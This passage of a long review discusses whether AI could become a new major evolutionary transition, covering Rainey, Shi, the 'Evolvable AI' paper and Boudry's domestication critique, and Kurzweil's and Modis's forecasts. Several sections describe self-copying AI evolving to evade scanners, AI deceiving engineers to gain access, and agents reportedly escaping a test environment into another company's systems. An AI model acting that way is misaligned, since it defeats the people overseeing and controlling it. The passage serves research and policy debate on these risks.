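However, franchise chains already copy manuals, recipes and training courses into new shops, though AI would make the copying cheaper and more exact. The bakery's staff are also much less tied to it than cells are to a body, because they can leave for another employer and their children do not belong to the firm. By the test that West and colleagues use, the bakery is not a new individual, because its staff could still have children if it closed. Selection could still shape such firms, much as it shapes franchise chains now, without turning the people in them into parts of a larger organism. Schönfeldt describes his results as preliminary.

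### What happened to the mitochondrion

Rainey bases his warning on the origin of the eukaryotic cell. In his account, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Human mitochondria now have 37 genes, compared with thousands in many free-living bacteria. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner that starts a transition will end up in control, so people could end up in the mitochondrion's position. They would still be essential, because they would reproduce and supply the energy, but the AI would coordinate the whole. Having made the AI would not protect them, because selection on the whole does not depend on where its parts came from.

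The example supports only part of this. Nobody knows whether the archaeon engulfed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded it, so the mitochondrion may not descend from the partner that started the transition. The writer Rao (2026) adds in *Our Eukaryotic Moment* that the order of events is still uncertain and the origin of the nucleus even less clear. Neither partner has full control either, since the nucleus contains genes that moved there from the mitochondria. The history does show that two partners can end up with very unequal roles and that neither may be able to leave.

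Biologists disagree about how alarming this would be. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), Hochberg calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because in many of life's great transitions the parts lost some autonomy and more stable forms of organisation emerged. Rainey thinks people today would probably be horrified by the result, though the people inside it might have little idea what they had lost. Both may be right, because a change can be good for the whole and bad for the people in it, and evolutionary theory addresses only the whole.

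The argument does not require superintelligence, since neither the archaeon nor the bacterium could think. An AI system could reach a controlling position just by keeping the records, making the schedules and choosing the recruits, even if every employee was cleverer. A single superintelligence that left no offspring would not produce a new individual by Rainey's standard, however much power it had. If a transition did take place, the new level would be the combination of people and AI rather than AI alone.

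### The missing rule of inheritance

No society has a rule like the one Rainey imagines, and his argument depends on it. The breeder's equation, a standard formula in genetics, makes the reason clear:

$$R = h^2 S$$

Here $S$ is the difference in some trait between the parents' average, counting each parent once per child, and the population average. $h^2$ is the share of that difference that the children inherit, and $R$ is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

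Suppose we score personal AI systems on how well they look after their users' health, and the parents' systems score 10 points above average. If each child's system is a full copy, the next generation's average rises by 10 points. If only a tenth of the difference carries over, it rises by 1 point. If every child opens a new account with the same company, it does not rise, however much the parents' systems affected the parents' health. A handed-down phone is closer to the new account than to the full copy, since the child will soon change the apps and adopt whatever friends are using. In the bacterial experiment, by contrast, nothing could pass between wells.

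Human generations are also slow. The experiment's 35 cycles took 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years each would take 875 years. A company that released two new models a year would release 50 in one generation, and its engineers' decisions would probably change AI far more than differences in family size could. Rainey's partial answer is that devices and operating systems can change as long as the system's learned state passes to the child. But that state would have to remain usable on each new model for centuries, or at least until the partnership could sustain itself.

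Language raises another problem. Children usually learn their parents' language, they depend on it to think and cooperate, and it is not part of their DNA. Yet Rainey lists language among the things that have changed human evolution without creating a new individual, because it stays outside biological inheritance and depends on the people who use it. Both reasons would also apply to an AI system that parents copied for their children. He could reply that neighbours share a language, whereas personal AI systems would differ between families, so selection could act on the differences. This seems a fair reply, but his case would then depend on families having different systems, and a few large companies now supply much of the world's AI.

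Rainey calls his analysis speculative, and Carmel and colleagues place it in the more speculative part of the research on human transitions. He does not predict that the transition will happen, but sets out conditions for recognising one, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026). ProSocial World's *Evolving AI*, the announcement of a Harvard meeting in October 2026, goes further and already places AI alongside the origin of cells and of animal societies. Nothing that exists today would meet Rainey's conditions for a transition in individuality.

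### Whether the whole would have a mind

Even if people and AI became one evolutionary individual, they might not think as one. Pea aphids and the bacteria inside them pass from generation to generation together, but they don't think together. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026), Edward Ruoyang Shi asks what more a human–AI whole would need to be a cognitive individual, meaning a system that maintains and revises its picture of the world as a unit. Shi, who studies language and memory at Tianjin University of Finance and Economics Pearl River College in China, looks for four properties.

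A woman might use an AI system to keep track of her mother's illness. The first property is influence in both directions, so that what she remembers changes the record and the record changes what she later remembers. The second is persistence, so that the shared account is still there months later. Third, she must be able to use the account for different purposes, such as planning a visit, explaining the situation to her brother or making sense of her own feelings. Finally, when a hospital letter shows that a date was wrong, the correction must change how both she and the system deal with the illness from then on.

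All four properties come in degrees. Shi sorts relations between people and AI into five levels and judges how far each has been reached:

| Level | Example of the relation | Shi's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | A person asks for a translation and moves on | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI organises notes, but the person sets the goals and checks the result | Common today |
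| Recurrent functional coupling | Person and AI develop a lasting routine in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | A shared history shapes what both do next | Possible with AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise one account of events | Not established |

Heavy dependence is not enough for the highest level. A driver may be unable to find her way without a navigation system, but the system remains an aid outside her mind. Shi also notes that AI systems can now store and retrieve records of past events, though engineers usually build that memory for particular tasks and, unlike a person's memory, it need not be tied to a life story or feelings. He thinks people and institutions should remain responsible for decisions unless there is separate evidence that an AI system can bear that responsibility.

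Shi acknowledges that his standard is a theoretical choice. He assumes that flexible thought depends on representations, internal states that stand for things in the world, while some theories of mind put more weight on the body and its surroundings. Researchers could still test much of his proposal, for example by studying whether months of keeping a shared record change what people recall when the AI system is switched off, and whether the change carries over to tasks the record wasn't meant for. Such a study would take a few years, whereas testing whether selection was acting on human–AI lineages would take several human generations.

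## Müller, Steels and Szathmáry: AI that evolves by natural selection

One of Rainey's routes to a union of people and AI depends on AI systems that reproduce and form their own lineages. Eörs Szathmáry, who drew up the 1995 list of major transitions with John Maynard Smith, has considered how such lineages might arise. In April 2026 he published *Evolvable AI*, subtitled "Threats of a new major transition in evolution", in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). His co-authors were Viktor Müller, a biologist in Budapest who studies the evolution of viruses, and Luc Steels, who founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel.

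In their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry define evolvable AI as AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think such systems may soon emerge from current research. The systems would not have to merge with people, as they do in Rainey's account, and could evolve in ways that harm people.

### What evolution needs from software

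Natural selection does not depend on cells or DNA, and software can supply everything it needs, as a comparison with bacteria makes clear:

| Ingredient | In bacteria | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A cell divides | A person, or the system itself, copies its files to another computer |
| Variation | Mutations, and genes from other bacteria | Further training, rewritten instructions or code, mixtures of two models |
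| Heredity | Each new cell receives the DNA | The copy has the same weights, instructions and stored memory |
| Selection | Some cells survive an antibiotic | Developers, users or the surroundings favour some versions, which then spread |

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Engineers can change some of a model's behaviour by adding an adapter, which is a small extra set of weights, or merge two models by combining their weights. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose that regulators treat such variants as genetic material.

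Suppose a firm downloads a model whose weights are public, trains it further on tax questions and publishes the result. Other firms copy and alter it, and the best altered version gets the most downloads. All four ingredients are present, although people carry out every step. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) that modern AI systems already meet the conditions for evolution. Whether this is dangerous depends on who or what selects the versions that get copied.

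### Breeders and ecosystems

In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which versions reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Computer scientists have used this method since the 1960s. Suppose a developer wants better instructions for a model that solves arithmetic problems. She writes twenty versions, tests them on the same hundred problems and keeps the best five. A language model then rewrites those five into twenty new ones, and she repeats the cycle. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two systems that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss, improve instructions in roughly this way. A third system they discuss, AutoML-Zero, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas of machine learning.

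In the "ecosystem" scenario, versions of an AI compete in an open environment with no set test, and those that spread and persist become more common, whatever traits help them do so. The main example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Programs in it copied themselves and competed for the computer's memory and processing time. Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. A parasite of 45 instructions soon evolved, which had lost the copying instructions and used a neighbour's. It took less time to copy because it was shorter. Hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them.

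Ray had not programmed any of these strategies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude that selfish behaviour is the default when things multiply, vary and inherit in an ecosystem. "Selfish" describes the effect of the behaviour, because a program of 45 instructions has no wishes. Tierra is good evidence that simple replicators will exploit one another, but its programs ran in a closed world where only copying mattered. An AI system on the internet would depend on computers that people own and can switch off.

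People would therefore try to remove it, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that incomplete removal would make things worse. Suppose a million copies of an AI system are spreading online, and ten of them carry a heritable change that hides them from a scanner. The scanner deletes 99.9 per cent of the rest, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and the ten hidden ones, so the hidden share rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the scanner runs again, about 1,000 ordinary copies and 9,900 hidden ones remain, and about nine in ten are now hidden. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in the same way.

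They also doubt that breeders can stay in control. Farmers have bred sheep for wool and cows for milk, and neither trait helps an animal escape. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which might help a system deceive them or get round their controls. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they therefore want human control over the reproduction of AI systems to be centralised, "absolute and complete". Nobody has that control any more over models whose weights are already public.

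### Why evolvability might matter more than human-level intelligence

Much of the debate about AI risk concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an arbitrary threshold. They think a more important one may be the point at which AI systems are complex enough to evolve greater complexity without help, because they could then keep improving whether or not anyone wanted them to.

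Müller, Steels and Szathmáry use examples from biology to argue that a threat need not be clever. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it changes the behaviour of dogs and other mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria released oxygen that poisoned earlier organisms and made much of the Earth uninhabitable for them. An AI system that copied itself efficiently could likewise do harm just by using electricity and computers that people need.

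These cases show that great harm does not require great intelligence. They are weaker evidence about AI in its first years of evolution, because rabies evolved its effects on mammals through a long history of selection in animal hosts. A newly evolvable program would have no such history, though it might draw on what people have written about persuasion and computer security.

The authors think AI could also evolve far faster than animals. Training alters a model's weights, and every later copy has the new weights. Biologists call this inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. A blacksmith's children, by contrast, are not born with his strong arms, because exercise does not alter the genes he passes on. An AI system might also work out which ability it lacked and look for public code that provided it, whereas an animal species has to wait for a lucky mutation.

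Evolution would speed up further if agents could copy useful traits from one another, as bacteria do with genes for antibiotic resistance. Suppose one agent in a thousand develops a trick that lets its descendants double in number every generation relative to the others. By inheritance alone, the trick would need about ten generations to reach half the population. With copying, all thousand agents could have it within one generation.

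But sharing on that scale would also make AI's evolution less like the kind that produced parasites. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as lineages share improvements freely, because the lines of descent become tangled. An agent that had taken its abilities from a hundred others would have no clear line of parents. Fast improvement would still matter, but Tierra would be a weaker guide to where it led.

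### Whether this would be a major transition

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest that evolvable AI could change both the units that evolve and what they are made of, and they call the result a possible "Life 2.0". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, they see early signs of a major transition: the growing complexity of AI systems, heredity through adapters and merged models, and teams of AI agents that work as larger units. They also name two thresholds that AI has not crossed. AI systems do not maintain themselves, since people supply their power and hardware, and the rules for deploying them still limit open-ended evolution.

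A major transition has two marks, a new form of inheritance and the loss of independent reproduction. The first fits this proposal better, because a model's weights store and pass on abilities in a way that neither genes nor language does. There is little evidence that AI agents have lost independent reproduction. An engineer can copy one agent from a team on its own, while a mitochondrion can multiply only inside a cell.

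Szathmáry says in the institute's release that in a new major transition evolvable AI might "replace or at least dominate humans". But a major transition doesn't require replacement, since bacteria are still abundant some two billion years after the first eukaryotic cells appeared. A population of programs that maintained and copied themselves would look more like a second origin of life than a step above culture, because its members would not be made of people or societies. It might pass all three tests for a new level without being built on the existing levels.

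Brooks thinks present trends do not yet qualify, because growth in scale, new ways of processing information and changes in what counts as a single unit all occur in ordinary evolution too, on a smaller scale. He thinks an entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify, for example, or a partnership in which people and machines evolve together until they form a new kind of individual, much like Rainey's composites of humans and AI.

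### Boudry and Friederich: AI as a domesticated species

In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day rule the world and that people would be to them what horses and dogs are to us. Early predictions that machines would evolve past us often assumed that evolution drives life towards perfection.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks avoided that assumption in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more offspring, and offspring resemble their parents. He concluded that natural selection will act on AI because companies will produce many systems, copy features of the successful ones and drop the others. In nature, selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and animals help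 one another mainly when they are related or can expect help in return. An AI system is not related to us, and one that far surpassed us might have little use for our help.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and owners let only some of them breed. In many breeds this has made dogs meek and obedient, because owners killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Selection leads reliably to selfishness only when it is blind, that is, when nobody chooses the outcome. They think Hendrycks starts with the broad definition of natural selection, which covers dog breeding, and draws conclusions that hold only for the blind kind.

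Boudry and Friederich replace the yes-or-no question with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how faithfully things copy themselves, how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than luck, and whether small changes have small effects. Most computer viruses copy themselves but hardly vary, and empires grow at different rates but have no clear births, so both are marginal cases. For AI, Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how much foresight guides the process. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and then choose which results to keep. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving altered copies of itself.

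They compare this with domestication, which biologists usually define by human control over breeding. Animals that regain control of their own reproduction "go feral". House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates. Domestication does not guarantee safety, since an army could breed AI weapons for lethality and they would still be domesticated, as guard dogs are.

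One objection is that a clever AI system could work out what its breeders wanted and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so the objection does not explain how selfishness evolved. They grant that AI might deceive people for other reasons and cause a catastrophe, but this would not be the work of natural selection, so their conclusion is narrower than it may sound. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry mentions one such reason, instrumental convergence, the theory that almost any goal gives a system grounds to protect itself. He thinks the theory rests on contested assumptions, but the argument from domestication does not refute it.

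### Many breeders

In the April paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Thousands of people download, alter and share public models. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select the version that keeps users online longest, and a criminal may select the one that best evades filters. Selfish traits could return at these later stages.

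Boudry replied in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many separate breeders is still breeding. No central programme produced medieval crops or most dog breeds, and different owners bred different dogs. If a platform breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from the platform owners' wish for profit, as with cigarettes. He also pointed out that chess programs have become far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control.

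The comparison with chess is limited because a chess program can act only on a board, while an AI agent may have a web browser and a bank account. The point about crops is better, but it is hard to reconcile with Boudry and Friederich's framework. They mention what Darwin called unconscious selection, in which people change a species by favouring certain animals without intending to change it. If a million users each keep the app they enjoy most, apps may become more addictive even though no user wanted that. This kind of selection lies between planned breeding and an open ecosystem. Boudry is right that it need not produce a desire for power, but nobody directs it.

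Boudry accepts that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or through malice, and that they would be hard to remove completely. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe, and he notes that parasites seldom wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, whereas a self-copying system that needed only electricity and computers would be our competitor, and competitors do drive one another extinct. Boudry mentions the large mammals that prehistoric people hunted to extinction, and replies that feral AI would have to face domesticated AI working for us.

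### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed this critique into a PNAS commentary, "Domesticated, not feral". He agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat but called the original paper's view of how close it is "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry responded in an online essay, *What Does AI Want?*

**Precaution.** The reply begins with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that the principle ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. He cites the air pollution that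 resulted from opposition to nuclear power, and the suspension of AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots that COVID itself caused more often. He allows that catastrophic and irreversible risks might be an exception, but doubts that expertise in machine learning qualifies anyone to say what an AI system would want.

The argument over the principle matters less for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would sacrifice little and which Boudry supports, than for licences and staged releases for all advanced AI. Those measures could delay useful products, so the likelihood of the danger matters a great deal in deciding on them.

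**Testing.** Müller and colleagues argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will be able to judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. If a system fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but in a hundred million uses it would occur about a hundred times. Boudry conceded that this is probably true and carries some risk, but noted that dog breeders also judged by behaviour for thousands of years without knowing about genes. His answer explains why opaque systems can still be domesticated, but it does less to address the worry about rare failures, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas a dog that turns vicious is only one animal.

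**Deception.** The reply argues that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people and could help them gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Boudry thinks that real deception requires something to gain. A moth doesn't know about the false eyes on its wings, but the genes for them spread because the pattern fools birds. A deployed language model's future doesn't depend on fooling anyone in this way. In his view, it produces deceptive text because people wrote such text, just as it will declare its love in a romantic story. Developers also train against deception when they notice it, so deceiving people lowers a model's chance of being copied.

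Boudry makes a good case that deception in present models did not evolve, but Müller and colleagues had allowed for that. Their argument does not depend on a motive, because a false message that persuades an engineer to grant access has the same result whether or not the model that wrote it stood to gain.

**Self-copying.** Müller and colleagues cite recent research in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without being told to. They say that evolution did not cause this copying, but that the copying makes the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry does not discuss these findings in his answer, but readers of his essay pressed him on a related event in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident weakens his claim that AI has always been under total domestication,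 since people briefly lost control of the agents. Besides copying and escape, the ecosystem scenario would require the copies to survive on computers that nobody was running for them, vary, and pass on the variations that helped.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether we were approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a vast history of selection in wild animals, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread them and that the comparison was about the warning. They wrote that all conceivable routes by which new animal diseases reach people were known before 2020, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all the routes, and thinks regulation would have made a pandemic less likely without ruling it out. On either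 reading, the analogy supports taking care but is not evidence of how near evolvable AI is.

### Thresholds that someone could check

A week after the reply, PNAS published a letter that tried to make the question more practical. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argued that regulators cannot use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until they can tell when a system has moved from one towards the other. They propose an assessment of five properties:

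1. Can the system copy itself or start new instances without a person?
2. Do its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next?
3. Can it change them, for example by rewriting its own code or merging with another model?
4. Does something such as a benchmark, user engagement or market success favour some versions over others?
5. Does it have access to an environment in which it can act, such as a web browser or cloud computers?

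A shop's chatbot that forgets every conversation and runs only where the shop installed it might have only the fourth property, because the shop will replace it if customers complain. An agent that rewrites its own tools, remembers the results and can rent computers would have all five. These judgements don't depend on how intelligent the system is. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record each version's ancestry and to forbid agents from deploying themselves without supervision or acquiring cloud computing on their own.

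These rules are clear, but most are prohibitions with no measurable threshold. The letter does not specify how much persistence or variation is too much, and many useful agents already have memory, tools and internet access. An assessment would probably flag many harmless systems unless it gave special weight to the first property, replication, because the others cannot produce a lineage without it.

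Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous and that nobody should release self-replicating agents. They disagree about how near such evolution is. Boudry sees no sign that current methods are close to it, because people still set the tests and decide which systems continue. Müller and colleagues think the remaining barriers are weakening quickly, though they too advise caution about any timescale. The most direct evidence of such evolution would be a population of AI systems that nobody was running, with variants that competed over many generations. Müller and colleagues do not want to wait for that evidence, because by then every imperfect attempt at control would favour the systems best able to escape it.

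## Kurzweil and Sutton: AI as the next age of the universe

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil and Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, both place AI in a history of the universe that starts with the first particles. Kurzweil bases his argument on how quickly earlier stages followed one another. Sutton adds that people should welcome the next stage even if it takes power from them. Neither argument requires AI systems to reproduce or compete, as evolvable AI would.

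### Six epochs

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, divides history into six epochs according to what carries information:

| Epoch | What carries information | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms and molecules | Carbon compounds that copy themselves |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Animals with brains |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells | Tools, and later computers |
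| 4. Technology | Designs of hardware and software | Machines that master the methods of biology, including human intelligence |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human knowledge and machines together | Intelligence, mostly non-biological, that spreads from Earth |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy throughout the universe | – |

Kurzweil calls the link between the epochs "indirection": evolution produces an ability and then uses it to produce the next stage. DNA built brains, for example, and brains invented computers. He thinks each stage also works faster than the one before. The most advanced mammals added about a cubic inch of brain every hundred thousand years, while by his estimate the computing power of machines was doubling every year. He also estimated that the rate at which people change their basic technical methods doubles every decade. The twenty-first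 century would then bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. (Steady doubling gives nearer 15,000, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind.)

The fifth epoch starts with what Kurzweil calls the Singularity, a period in which technology changes so fast that it permanently transforms human life. He expects people to merge with their machines rather than be replaced by them.

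Kurzweil's scheme uses something like the test of information, which works well for DNA, brains and designs but badly for the two ends of the series. A physicist can describe an atom's structure as information, but nothing reads or copies that structure the way a cell copies its genes. The fifth epoch joins two existing carriers of information and adds no new one. Kurzweil also goes straight from brains to technology, with no separate epoch for society and its language, law and customs. His scheme therefore gives little support to the view that AI is the level above culture.

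### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's main evidence that the stages arrive faster and faster is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is a key event, such as the first mammals or the invention of printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next event. The first complex cells came two billion years after the origin of life, while the World Wide Web came only fourteen years after the personal computer.

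Both axes are logarithmic, so the step from 10 years to 100 is as long as the step from one million to ten million. On linear axes, everything since the dinosaurs would be squeezed into one edge of the page. On logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the computer. Kurzweil takes the line to show that evolution has sped up continually and that technology has carried on from biology without a break.

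The journalist Kevin Drum noticed that the line on Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended it to the present and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil replied by email that a line of this kind cannot be extended, because a logarithmic scale of "years ago" cannot show future dates, and that the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right that the line cannot be extended, but there is reason to doubt that it shows even the past acceleration.

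### Why the line always runs to the present

Suppose a historian picks one key event 4 billion years ago, the next 2 billion years ago, the next 1 billion years ago, and so on. If an event happened $t$ years ago, the next one happened $t/2$ years ago, so the gap $g$ between them is also $t/2$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log g = \log t - \log 2$$

This is the equation of a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. Some of the points on it are:

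| Halvings so far | Event happened | Time to the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 billion years ago | 2 billion years |
| 10 | 3.9 million years ago | 2 million years |
| 20 | 3,800 years ago | 1,900 years |
| 25 | 120 years ago | 60 years |
| 30 | 3.7 years ago | 1.9 years |
| 38 | 5 days ago | Under 3 days |

The rule includes no date, so the line always ends at the time when someone applies it. A historian in 1900 might have listed James Watt's steam engine patent (1769), the Liverpool and Manchester Railway (1830), the first lasting transatlantic telegraph cable (1866), Edison's power station in New York (1882) and the discovery of X-rays (1895). The gaps are 61, 36, 16 and 13 years, and they would lie close to a straight line pointing to 1900. On Kurzweil's chart, the telephone, electricity and radio share one point. By 2005, events that would have crowded the end of a chart made in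 1900 had merged, and newer ones had taken their place.

The writer Kevin Kelly made the same objection in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, first posted in 2006. He imagined Benjamin Franklin drawing the chart in 1800 and concluding that the great change was about to happen. Kurzweil again rejected the extended line in his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) and said his argument never depended on growth reaching infinity. He argued that smooth growth can still transform the world once the numbers are large enough. The early internet's growth from 10,000 computers to 80,000 interested a few thousand scientists, but its growth from 10 million to 80 million affected nearly everyone.

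That is a fair point about the internet, but the chart is still only compatible with acceleration, not evidence for it. Historians have good reasons to choose events roughly as the imaginary one did, because recent events have left more records and nobody yet knows which of them will turn out to be minor. If important changes had come at a steady rate for 4 billion years, a historian who kept one change for each halving would still draw the same line.

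### Fifteen lists and one window

To answer the charge that he had picked his events to suit his case, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of events from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. All of them gave roughly the same line.

The physicist Theodore Modis compiled most of this collection. In *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006), he wrote that he had tried to find independent sources and "did not succeed very well". One list reached him without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. In both cases, the other twelve lists heavily influenced him. One of those twelve came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil also counted a fifteenth list as a source, although it was an average that Modis had made from thirteen of the others.

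Even fifteen honest, independent lists would not show that the acceleration is real, because their compilers could all have given recent events too much importance. They were all human, had learned history from similar books and were looking back from roughly the same date. Comparing their lists with ones made in 1800 or 1900 would be a better check. If the acceleration is real, the gaps between early events would stay the same from list to list, while the gaps between modern events would shrink over time, judged by a fixed standard of importance.

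Modis later widened his data. He wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) includes 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. But a language model trained on human writing will tend to repeat the events that people already consider important, so its choices are not independent of theirs.

Kurzweil has better evidence in a different chart, which shows how long the telephone, television, the mobile phone and other devices took to reach mass use. Adoption times do not depend on when the historian lives, and Kurzweil plots them against an ordinary time axis. But a century of consumer products is evidence only about recent technology, and can't show whether matter, life and brains belong to the same trend.

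### Modis's S-curve

Modis also objects to the shape of Kurzweil's forecast. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) he argues that natural growth never stays exponential. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as the grass runs out, and their numbers trace an S-shaped curve:

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}}$$

Here $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ the midpoint and $a$ the steepness. Early on, this curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. With a ceiling of 100, the matching exponential is at 5.3 when the S-curve reaches 5, at 15 when the S-curve reaches 13, and at 100 when the S-curve reaches 50. Years of steady doubling therefore do not show that the doubling will continue.

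Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, estimated how much complexity each of 28 milestones added, from the Big Bang to the internet. He assumed that all of them were equally important and that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by another after 25 years therefore adds twice as much complexity as one followed by another after 50. An exponential and an S-curve fitted the results about equally well, except at the most recent point. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with the gaps shrinking towards zero in about 2022, but Modis saw no milestone of the required size in any of those five predicted years. The S-curve put the next milestones in 2033 and 2078.

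In his 2025 paper, Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet and expects the next around 2050. By that count, the S-curve forecast was ten years too late and the exponential forecast fourteen years too early, which slightly favours Modis if his choice of milestone is right. Counting the smartphone as a milestone would change the result. His measure of complexity also comes entirely from the dates on the lists, so any bias in the lists affects the S-curve.

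S-curves can also mislead forecasters, because the ceiling is hard to estimate while growth continues. In 2012 Modis wrote that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population. More than 90 per cent of Americans now use the internet.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, re-analysed the same series and found that a simple curve that rises to infinity in about 2029 fits it very closely. He takes the date as a turning point after which change will slow down, which is nearer to Modis's view than to Kurzweil's. But the imaginary historian's events would also fit this type of curve, with the infinite point at the historian's own present. The selection of events alone would produce a date within a few decades of when the lists were made.

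### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his dates on computing power, so they could be right even if the countdown chart is worthless. He estimated that simulating all the regions of a human brain would take about $10^{16}$ calculations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach human capacity by 2010, personal computers to reach it by 2020, and good software models of human intelligence to exist by the mid-2020s. He forecast that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In this test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He set the Singularity at 2045, when the non-biological intelligence created in one year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005.

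In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He expects people to connect their brains to computers in the 2030s and to expand their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

Kurzweil's forecast about conversation has held up well. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges talk for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to act like a particular kind of person, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's own standard is stricter, since his 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews.

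Kurzweil's hardware forecast did worse. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity*, a newsletter essay, reports that computing power for a given price was about a hundred times lower than he had predicted, even by his own data. He also thought that scanning and copying the brain would supply much of the software, whereas today's language models learned mostly from text that people wrote. Human-level AI in 2029 would therefore support his date more than his account of how it would arise. It would also leave open whether such AI begins a new epoch or belongs to an existing one.

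### Sutton's four ages

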